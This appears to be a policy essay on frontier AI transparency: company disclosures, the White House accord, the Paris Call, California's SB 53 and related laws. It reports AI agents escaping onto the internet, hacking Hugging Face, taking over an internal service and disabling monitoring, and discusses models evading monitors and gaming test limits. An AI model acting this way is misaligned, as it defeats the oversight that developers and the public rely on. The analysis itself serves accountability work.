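Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025. The company said that the first release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available. Some people defended Google by pointing out, correctly, that the wording of its promise did not require a report on the same day as the model, but the public was already using the "experimental" version.

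OpenAI said that GPT-4.1, which it released the following month, had no system card because it was not a frontier model. Whether this broke the promise depends on whether "frontier" meant the best models of 2023 or the best at the time of release. GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4, the standard in 2023, but by April 2025 OpenAI was already selling stronger reasoning models. The explanation is reasonable if the frontier moves, but it also lets a company exempt a widely used product by pointing to a better one.

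Anthropic's 2023 safety framework committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 the company openly dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the less careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the revised framework, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular risk reports.

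Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race supports this argument, because a leader with close rivals loses its lead by being careful. But Anthropic already had close rivals in 2023, which suggests that the original promise was never very realistic. The revision also replaced a promise to act with a promise to disclose, and disclosure only helps if someone can respond to it. In its share prospectus, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic later told investors that its call to slow the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". It did postpone a training run that November, but without a standing commitment, outsiders cannot predict when it would do so again.

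Ajeya Cotra expected something like this in May 2025, when she worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded Transformer. She told Transformer that companies would probably break their safety policies, at least in spirit, if AI reached high levels of risk within a few years, because they would not have time to prepare. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead of breaking it. A company is only weakly constrained by a policy it can rewrite, but publishing the policy still lets outsiders compare versions and ask for the reasons behind changes.

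### What to disclose about internal models

All of these promises concerned models that the public could use, or training that had not yet happened. Charnock and colleagues drew up questions about internally deployed models in four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They also considered how an honest answer would hurt the company and how to reduce that harm. The table applies one question from each category to an invented company.

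| Question | Invented answer | Cost of publishing it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities:** How is the internal model related to the public ones? | It comes from a new training run, and no public model shares its base | Rivals learn of the run long before the release | Delay: tell regulators and auditors now, and the public a little later |
| **Usage:** What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | 40 per cent; another model reviews the rest | Rivals learn how the company works, and regulators may be alarmed | Summary: tell the public that models make and review some changes, and give trusted outsiders the details |
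| **Safety mitigations:** How has the company tested its safeguards? | Staff prompted the model to fool its monitor, and it succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts | An attacker or a misaligned model could learn how to evade the monitor | Confidential channel: send the results to outside experts in encrypted form, and publish a redacted version |
| **Governance:** Who can use the model? | 300 researchers, 20 of whom have a version without the usual refusals | Reveals sensitive staffing details, and perhaps lax controls | Summary for the public, with the full list for regulators in confidence |

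Companies have already answered some of these questions without obvious harm. Anthropic disclosed that employees reported being four times as productive on average with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the company had set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before using it widely. OpenAI disclosed that researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run. According to Charnock and colleagues, publishing how a company trains a model to behave well is also usually safe, but publishing the details of a monitor can show people how to get around it.

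For a company unwilling to answer everything, they picked out four questions with large benefits and small costs:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- How much of the work on the training process does a human expert review, and how?

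A company could put the answers in its system cards, but then it might never report internal work unconnected to a release. Charnock and colleagues prefer separate reports, at least every 90 days and sooner if the company's internal use changes significantly. They acknowledge that a company might rush or slant a report prompted by such a change, since it also decides which changes are significant.

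Some disclosures could do harm even in summary. If a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals may move theirs too, so Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures out of public reports. A company might also cite a rival's weaker rules to justify its own, or avoid examining itself closely so that it has nothing bad to report.

More fundamentally, outsiders often cannot check the answers. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written claim can embarrass them later. Written reports did help regulators act against Cruise, but only after a crash on a public street gave them something to compare the reports with. If the invented company's true review rate were 10 per cent, outsiders would need access to its systems to find out.

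### Pachocki's figures and proposed limits

The pretraining losses that Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November 2026 were more sensitive than anything in a normal system card. Pachocki's essay also proposed using this measure to set limits for the whole industry. Loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is

P = e^L,

where L is the loss, calculated with natural logarithms. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it had to choose between four equally likely ones.

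Assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 and GPT-4 about 2.5. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year when one with a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, began producing groundbreaking results. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.7, or a perplexity of about 2, which would make a model about as uncertain at each step as someone guessing a coin toss.

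Pachocki did not know what those abilities would be. He expected models to become more aware of being tested and harder to audit, and wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate such models by the time anyone first used them. He also wanted an industry standard with a first limit that developers would not pass until they had met a specific goal in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He saw this as urgent partly because he thought AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for alignment and monitoring research to keep up.

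The figures let outsiders check some earlier guesses. In October 2025 Transformer reported an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI had used less computation to pretrain GPT-5 than GPT-4.5. The published curve is consistent with that estimate, because the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. But better data or algorithms can also change the loss, so the curve does not confirm the estimate. Outsiders can also see that progress sped up sharply in 2026, but they cannot check OpenAI's explanation that this came mostly from long-term research and computing investments, and to a smaller extent from automation.

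With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, explaining that the comparison worked because both companies' models split text into tokens the same way.

Loss per token can be misleading when models split text differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the text into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.8. If the other splits it into 200 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0, which looks much worse. Suleyman suggested dividing by bytes instead, which would give both models a score of 200/(1,000 × ln 2), or about 0.29 bits per byte.

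Even after dividing by bytes, a model's score depends on the text used to test it. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and a model can be good at predicting code but worse at predicting medical writing. *Paloma* (Magnusson et al., 2023) introduced a test covering 546 kinds of English text and code, to avoid assuming that a score on one kind carries over to the rest. Companies that choose their own test data can pick text that suits their models.

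It would also be hard to choose a sensible limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. This is a reason not to treat any particular number as safe, but it also supports Pachocki's wish to stop somewhere before finding out. Some text is inherently unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Near the floor, a small fall in the loss may bring a large gain in ability. A company could also stay within a limit on loss while making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning, which hardly affects the measure.

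PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the essay did not propose a specific first limit or a date for one. Sam Altman suggested companies could discuss perplexity as part of the standards they had already agreed to develop under an accord with President Trump.

### The White House accord

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), which cites reporting by Semafor, the idea came from a conversation between Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft to the other executives.

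The accord is one page long, plus signatures. Each company agrees to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models do not hack into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor each check that this monitoring works. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards.

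Unlike the 2023 promise about safety reports, these terms cover training as well as release. If they had been in force and working that spring, OpenAI's internal team should have reacted to the agents that were escaping onto the internet in May. But none of the four measures requires a company to publish anything or report to the government, so the auditor and the board may learn much that the public never hears.

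The accord has no penalties and, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), does not settle who picks the auditors or what standards they use. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. In Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the computer scientist Shri Narayanan saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought only legal liability, regulation and a change in race dynamics would reduce the danger. The accord acknowledges that the companies' commitments might later become law.

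Some large developers did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting without signing. The plan to set common standards also faces a legal difficulty, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to pace development. Pachocki's proposal for common limits could face the same challenge.

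The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of December, each company should form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, it should have minimum standards in place, and it will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish an audit, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside it has judged whether its controls work.

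### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, asks for much more public disclosure. Developers agree to tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them, and maintain ways to shut them down. Signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which draws on a French presidency statement, adds that governments plan to create confidential whistleblower channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

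Companies often choose different tests for their system cards, or run the same test in different ways, so readers cannot always compare two models. Standard formats would solve this problem, and a shared repository would also make missing results easier to notice.

The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, according to A Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the meeting, but Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that Trump had told the United Nations in September that his government rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Britain and Japan also took part but are not on A Haber's list, though one Canadian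 report counted Japan as a supporter.

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and six others |
| **Governments** | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway |
| **Outside checks** | An auditor for each company | Evaluation by independent experts |
| **Who sees the results** | The company's board | The public, if the results are not sensitive |
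| **Dates** | December 2026 and January 2027 for first steps | None |
| **Penalties** | None | None |

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised more than their competitors by signing both the accord, which includes audits, and the Paris Call, which includes public reporting. Of these two commitments, Google and Meta have agreed only to audits, and Microsoft only to public reporting.

Neither document gives anyone the power to act if a company does nothing. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French government's statement about the Paris Call. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, said he had nothing against the text. He thought it would fail without regulators to follow it up, because earlier voluntary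 measures had failed.

### Why voluntary disclosure erodes

A company that discloses a problem pays for it alone, while the benefits go partly to its competitors. Suppose there are n companies. Each disclosure costs the company that makes it c and creates public trust in the industry worth b, which all n companies share equally. A company also gains r from its own reputation for being open. It will disclose if

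b/n + r ≥ c.

With six companies, b = 6, c = 2 and no reputational gain, each disclosure gives every company 1 and takes 2 from the company that makes it. If all six disclose, each gets 6 − 2 = 4. A company that stops while the other five continue gets 5, so it does better by stopping. If all six stop for this reason, each gets nothing. A reputational gain of more than 1 would make disclosure worthwhile for each company.

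The actual benefits and drawbacks of disclosure are harder to measure, but companies seem to be disclosing less. OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2, citing competition as well as safety. Fewer companies agreed to report to the transparency index in 2025 than the year before. The law can also discourage disclosure. Shareholders can sue over important facts missing from a prospectus, so a newly listed company that publishes an internal figure has to explain why investors did not see it earlier. thezvi thought this might keep Anthropic from matching OpenAI's disclosure until 14 December, when restrictions on its public statements after the share sale were due to end.

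Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, twelve days after Pachocki's essay. Between the two, Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for disclosing more than Anthropic; Cotra, now at METR, urged other companies to follow; and thezvi called on Anthropic by name. Microsoft had already published its figure. This is the best recent evidence that reputational pressure gets companies to disclose, because the pressure was public and specific and the response was quick. It is not proof, since Anthropic also wanted to support its own case for slowing AI development and may have planned to publish anyway.

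The example also suggests that reputation works best when a rival has already published a comparable figure and the company's own figure is flattering. OpenAI had published a number that others could match, so everyone could see who had not, and Microsoft's figure put its model close to one of OpenAI's. Neither condition holds for a failed safety test on an internal model, because no rival has published an equivalent result and a company that published one would look worse than those that had kept quiet.

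## What the law makes companies disclose

A law can make a company report a failed safety test whether or not its rivals report theirs. The United States has no such federal law for AI. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) noted in September that companies still had no federal duty to report dangerous incidents when they happen. Three states have passed their own laws, and companies have had to comply with the European Union's rules since August 2025.

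### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It deals with "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

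New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California closely. The EU's AI Act is broader, and a separate Code of Practice explains how a company can comply with the Act's rules on frontier models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show that it complies in another way. The table relies mainly on METR's comparison of the laws, updated in July 2026.

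| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties January 2028 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations and deployed in the EU; officials can add or exempt models |
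| **Published** | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new release | The same, with a more detailed framework | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly audit | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| **Sent to officials** | Confidential summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus a statement identifying the developer | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
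| **Incident deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Penalties** | Up to $1 million per violation | Similar | Similar, plus $1,000 a day for operating without a current statement | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

American laws make companies disclose more to the public than European rules do, but less to officials. A Californian can read a company's whole safety framework, apart from redactions, while a European may get only a summary. But before a company puts a model on the European market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report describing the model's architecture and capabilities and explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. No American state receives a comparable confidential report.

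Europe's maximum penalty is also much larger. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million there, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it for failing to. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause training, as it did in February 2026. It might even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, since those are harder to violate.

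### What a company can redact

In American law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what outsiders want to know about a frontier model could qualify, including its training data and the design of its safeguards. SB 53 lets a company black out parts of its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and keep the full version for five years.

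Suppose a framework states that the company will not use a model widely if the model succeeds in more than a certain percentage of sabotage tests, and the company redacts the percentage. Readers would learn that a limit exists and the company's stated reason for hiding it, but not whether the limit is 1 per cent or 40. The company might have a good reason, since a model with access to the limit could deliberately score just under it. It might also be hiding a limit that people would find alarming.

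Companies don't need approval before redacting. The Attorney General could argue later that a redaction was unnecessary, and the original should still exist under the five-year rule. SB 53 requires companies to explain redactions but not omissions, so a company whose framework never included a numerical limit has no redaction to explain. Illinois will let companies redact the public copy of an audit, but officials can ask to see the redacted parts.

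### California's summaries of internal risk

SB 53 is one of the few laws that deal directly with models nobody outside the company can use. It requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the Office in writing.

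The statute does not list what a summary must contain. A good summary would cover what the model can reach inside the company, how staff tested it and what went wrong, but a few sentences concluding that the risk is low might also comply. Because the statute requires a summary of "any" assessment, a company that made none would have nothing to summarise. It would still have to follow its framework, which must explain how it assesses and manages the risk from internal use. The strength of the summaries therefore depends on how much assessment the company has promised to do.

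Inside the Office, only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that the Office or the Attorney General can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. The public cannot see them, because the law exempts them from California's public records act.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal models, but late amendments removed this requirement, according to a California Assembly analysis from September 2025. The amendments also limited some reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

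Charnock and colleagues recommended that companies give regulators sensitive details confidentially and publish a summary. California's arrangement also relies on confidential reports, but it gives officials a summary instead of the details and does not include a public summary.

A quarterly summary could have missed the risk that emerged at OpenAI in 2026. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company's agents began finding credentials for Hugging Face around the time they first escaped onto the internet in May, though these credentials were apparently unrelated to the later break-in. A summary sent at the end of June could have warned the state more than a week before the attack, but only if OpenAI had recognised the escapes as part of a catastrophic risk, which its leaders had not yet done. A reporting duty only passes on a company's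 own judgement unless somebody reads the report and asks questions.

### The law's first year

When SB 53 took effect, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers from early 2026.

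The law did not apply in its first big test, the Hugging Face break-in in July. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to meet the reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon afterwards, and Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these triggered the law either.

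The reason is probably the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four kinds of event:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

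OpenAI's agents broke into another company and copied its code, but they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive its staff. Under the same definition, a developer would not have to tell California if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, unless somebody was hurt. The European Code gives companies five days to report a theft of weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

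An episode that OpenAI reported in October comes closer to the fourth kind of incident. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company had discovered that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. Whether the episode counts depends on how much danger it showed and whether the agents used deception. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed a report with the state, because incident reports are also exempt from the public records act. The Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymous, combined information about incidents every year from January 2027, which should at least show whether companies have reported any.

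OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and to require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face. They would not clearly cover the events of 5 July, when OpenAI found that agents had taken over one of its own internal services. Yet an early report of those events would have been more useful than a later report of the attack.

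In his executive order of 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom went further than OpenAI's request and asked experts how to extend the definition to loss-of-control incidents in general. Two months later, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out the experts' recommendations. Under these, the state would write minimum safety standards itself, require more incident reports, and be able to order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. It could also require information about automated AI research and limit how far companies take it. Most of these changes would need new legislation.

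### What a lawsuit uncovered

No company is publicly known to have been fined under SB 53. California sued OpenAI on 16 November under older laws against public nuisances and unfair competition. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company had found.

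The case shows that investigators can learn much more than the reporting law reveals. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but told investigators about more than 80. If so, the public was unaware of about two-thirds of the incidents. Not all the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

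The complaint also gives new details about OpenAI's improved monitoring. It says that on 20 September an agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for two more hours before human reviewers stepped in. A public statement that the monitoring had worked would have been accurate about the detection but would have omitted the two-hour delay.

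California had served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, in September. In November, Bonta's office complained that the company still had not answered detailed questions about the incidents, which "may just be the tip of the iceberg". OpenAI said it had engaged constructively. The subpoena came only after a public attack on another company, so subpoenas of this kind are not much help with a model that has never caused visible trouble.

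### One internal model under four laws

To see how the laws apply to a hidden model, imagine a company with $2 billion in annual revenue in 2028, after the Illinois audit and framework duties have started. It has trained its largest model yet, which staff in California, New York, Illinois and Ireland use for AI research. Nobody outside the company has access to the model.

The first stage of training took 8 × 10^25 operations, and later reinforcement learning took another 4 × 10^25. SB 53 counts both stages, so the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold of 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model. If the company had used only 1.5 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total would be 9.5 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

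| | Trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations | Trained with 9.5 × 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| **California** | Published framework, confidential risk summaries, incident reports | No duties |
| **New York** | The same, plus a disclosure statement | No duties |
| **Illinois** | The same, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit | No duties |
| **EU** | Framework and incident reports, if internal use counts | The same |

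Even if its model is above the threshold, the company in the example can avoid publishing a transparency report for years by keeping the model to itself. The American laws require a report only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving it to an outside group mainly for testing doesn't count, but a limited release does. So if Claude Mythos Preview was above the threshold, California's law required a report as soon as Anthropic gave its partners the model to use.

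In California, a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so it must start complying before the model is finished. A model with a planned total of 9.5 × 10^25 operations triggers no duties at any stage.

If the company also had a larger model, it would have to write a framework and send summaries about the larger model. Neither requirement would cover the smaller model, however dangerous its work, and the law would encourage but not require the company to report incidents involving it.

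The European threshold is ten times lower, so both versions exceed it. How the AI Act applies to internal use is uncertain. The Act covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", and *Internal Deployment Gaps* argues that this includes most internal models used for real work. It relies on a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

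But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The company could argue that its AI research is such a process. The AI Office could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product. A recital helps courts interpret the law but does not create duties by itself, and nobody has yet tested the question. If the model and everyone using it stayed in the United States, the EU's claim would be even weaker.

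### Leading models below the threshold

By Kaplan's account, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that led the field, fall below the threshold in California's law. For those models, documents such as the system card are voluntary, even when they look exactly like the ones the law requires for models above the threshold.

Because the law applies only above a set amount of training computation, it weakens as developers' methods become more efficient. If better methods let a company train an equally capable model with a third of the computation, a model that would have needed 1.5 × 10^26 operations needs only 5 × 10^25. The law no longer covers that model, though it can do the same damage. A developer near the threshold could also stop training slightly early to avoid the duties, but giving up some capability to avoid a few reports usually wouldn't be worthwhile.

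Outsiders can seldom check whether a model is large enough for the law to cover it, and California keeps no register of frontier developers. If a model has no transparency report, outsiders cannot tell whether the company has broken the law or the model is too small to need one.

A simple threshold still has advantages. A company can calculate whether a model will cross it before training starts, when it can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do. The threshold also spares small companies and universities. Lawmakers could keep these advantages while covering more models, either by lowering the threshold or by adding any model that outperforms those already covered. The second option requires agreement on how to measure performance. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to change the definition.

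### Gaps in rules for internal models

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper examined these problems in January 2026 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They compared the California, New York and European rules with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three kinds of gaps.

California and New York require a company to review its risk assessments before it decides to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so it is unclear when the requirement applies. "Extensively" could refer to how many staff use the model, how long they use it, or how much the company relies on its work. A model often moves gradually from an experiment to an everyday tool, so there may be no point at which anyone decides to use it extensively. The federal proposal would prohibit a company from releasing a model without complying,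 but this has no effect on a model the company never releases.

Kwon and Casper also found that compliance checks are too static for models that keep changing. They describe a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and gives new work throughout February. The company decides which changes are significant enough to disclose, and it may judge each one too small. But a model that got 1 per cent better at a task every day would be about 82 per cent better after 60 days, even if no single day's change looked important. The European Code calls for a new evaluation after certain changes, such as access to more tools, but it also leaves much of the judgement to the developer.

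Regulators still know less than the companies they oversee. A regulator usually has to know that a law applies to a company before it can demand documents, but for an internal model, the evidence for that is in those documents. The federal proposal would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and weights, which is far more than California gets, but officials would first have to know whom to ask and about what. New York's disclosure statements partly solve this by identifying the developers, though not their internal models.

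Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site who can see monitoring data as it comes in. By contrast, an AI regulator who receives a summary every three months has no independent way to check it.

Kwon and Casper accept that lawmakers cannot easily close these gaps. A model that helps with research does useful work while being tested, and a rule that treated every experiment as deployment would burden harmless research. OpenAI's escapes in May support their concern about information more than their concern about scope, since officials would not have learned of the escapes from a clearer definition of "extensively".

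### Whether to trust companies first

The best defence of a law that relies so heavily on companies is that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on SB 53, calls this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts too soon may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose evidence, and gives officials a way to check some of it. Lawmakers can then use what the state has learned to write the next law.

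The report concentrates on how California should carry out the law. Officials have to decide which companies it applies to, how detailed a framework must be, and which incident reports need attention first. These decisions largely determine how useful the law is. If the Office of Emergency Services accepts a vague framework from one company, the others will have little reason to write better ones.

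Ziosi and colleagues also want California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives reports of serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Since the work was done, one of the writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to the project to OpenAI. Some of them therefore now have an interest in how California applies the law.

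The weak point in this defence is that SB 53 gives California no independent means of testing the information companies have been sending it since January. Two newer California laws are meant to supply outside auditors and verifiers. Until those laws are working, the disclosures are mainly evidence of what companies are willing to report.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, objects to copying SB 53 nationally and argues that transparency is not enough. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are compatible as long as a federal disclosure law is followed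 by further requirements.

### The industry's objections

Technology lobbyists have argued that even these light duties do harm. Jacobs (2025), in *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, reported that the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, thought SB 53 would discourage start-ups and encourage young companies to build elsewhere. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz feared that regulating how companies develop AI would slow innovation and strengthen the biggest companies.

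The objection about start-ups is weak against SB 53. Very few new companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations. One that could would have only limited duties if its revenue were less than $500 million. It would have to publish basic facts such as a model's intended uses, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and respect its employees' right to raise concerns. The large companies were also less hostile to the bill than their lobbyists were. Anthropic supported it, and Meta called it constructive.

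A more serious complaint is that every state may write different rules. Senator Ted Cruz called such a patchwork "cataclysmic". So far the three state laws are very similar, and a company that reports every critical incident within 72 hours will meet the ordinary deadline in all of them. But it will still have to deal with separate agencies, disclosure statements and definitions, and the differences will grow if California adopts its experts' recommendations. A single federal law would be simpler, but its effect on safety would depend on whether Congress chose the strongest state rules or the weakest.

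Companies could also object that officials may leak what they receive. This concern is fair, because a state office may hold confidential summaries from every leading developer, and these would interest foreign spies. The risk is a reason to protect the documents well and to leave out technical details that could help an attacker, but it hardly justifies withholding a simple statement that a model escaped from its test environment.

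### What securities law adds

A company that sells shares to the public takes on a separate set of disclosure duties. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus describing its business, finances and risks before its share sale in November 2026. These duties apply even to companies whose models use too little computation to meet any AI law's threshold, but they cover only information that is "material" to investors.

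In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, because it would significantly change the total mix of information available. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

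Suppose a company worth $1 trillion finds that an internal model has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that kills 200 people. If the accident would cost the company $5 billion in compensation and lost business, the expected cost is

0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million,

or 0.005 per cent of the company's value. Courts don't decide materiality by a fixed percentage, and an accident like this could also damage the company's reputation or lead to strict new laws. Still, the company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that investors don't need to know. The people who might die would see it differently, but securities law doesn't ask them.

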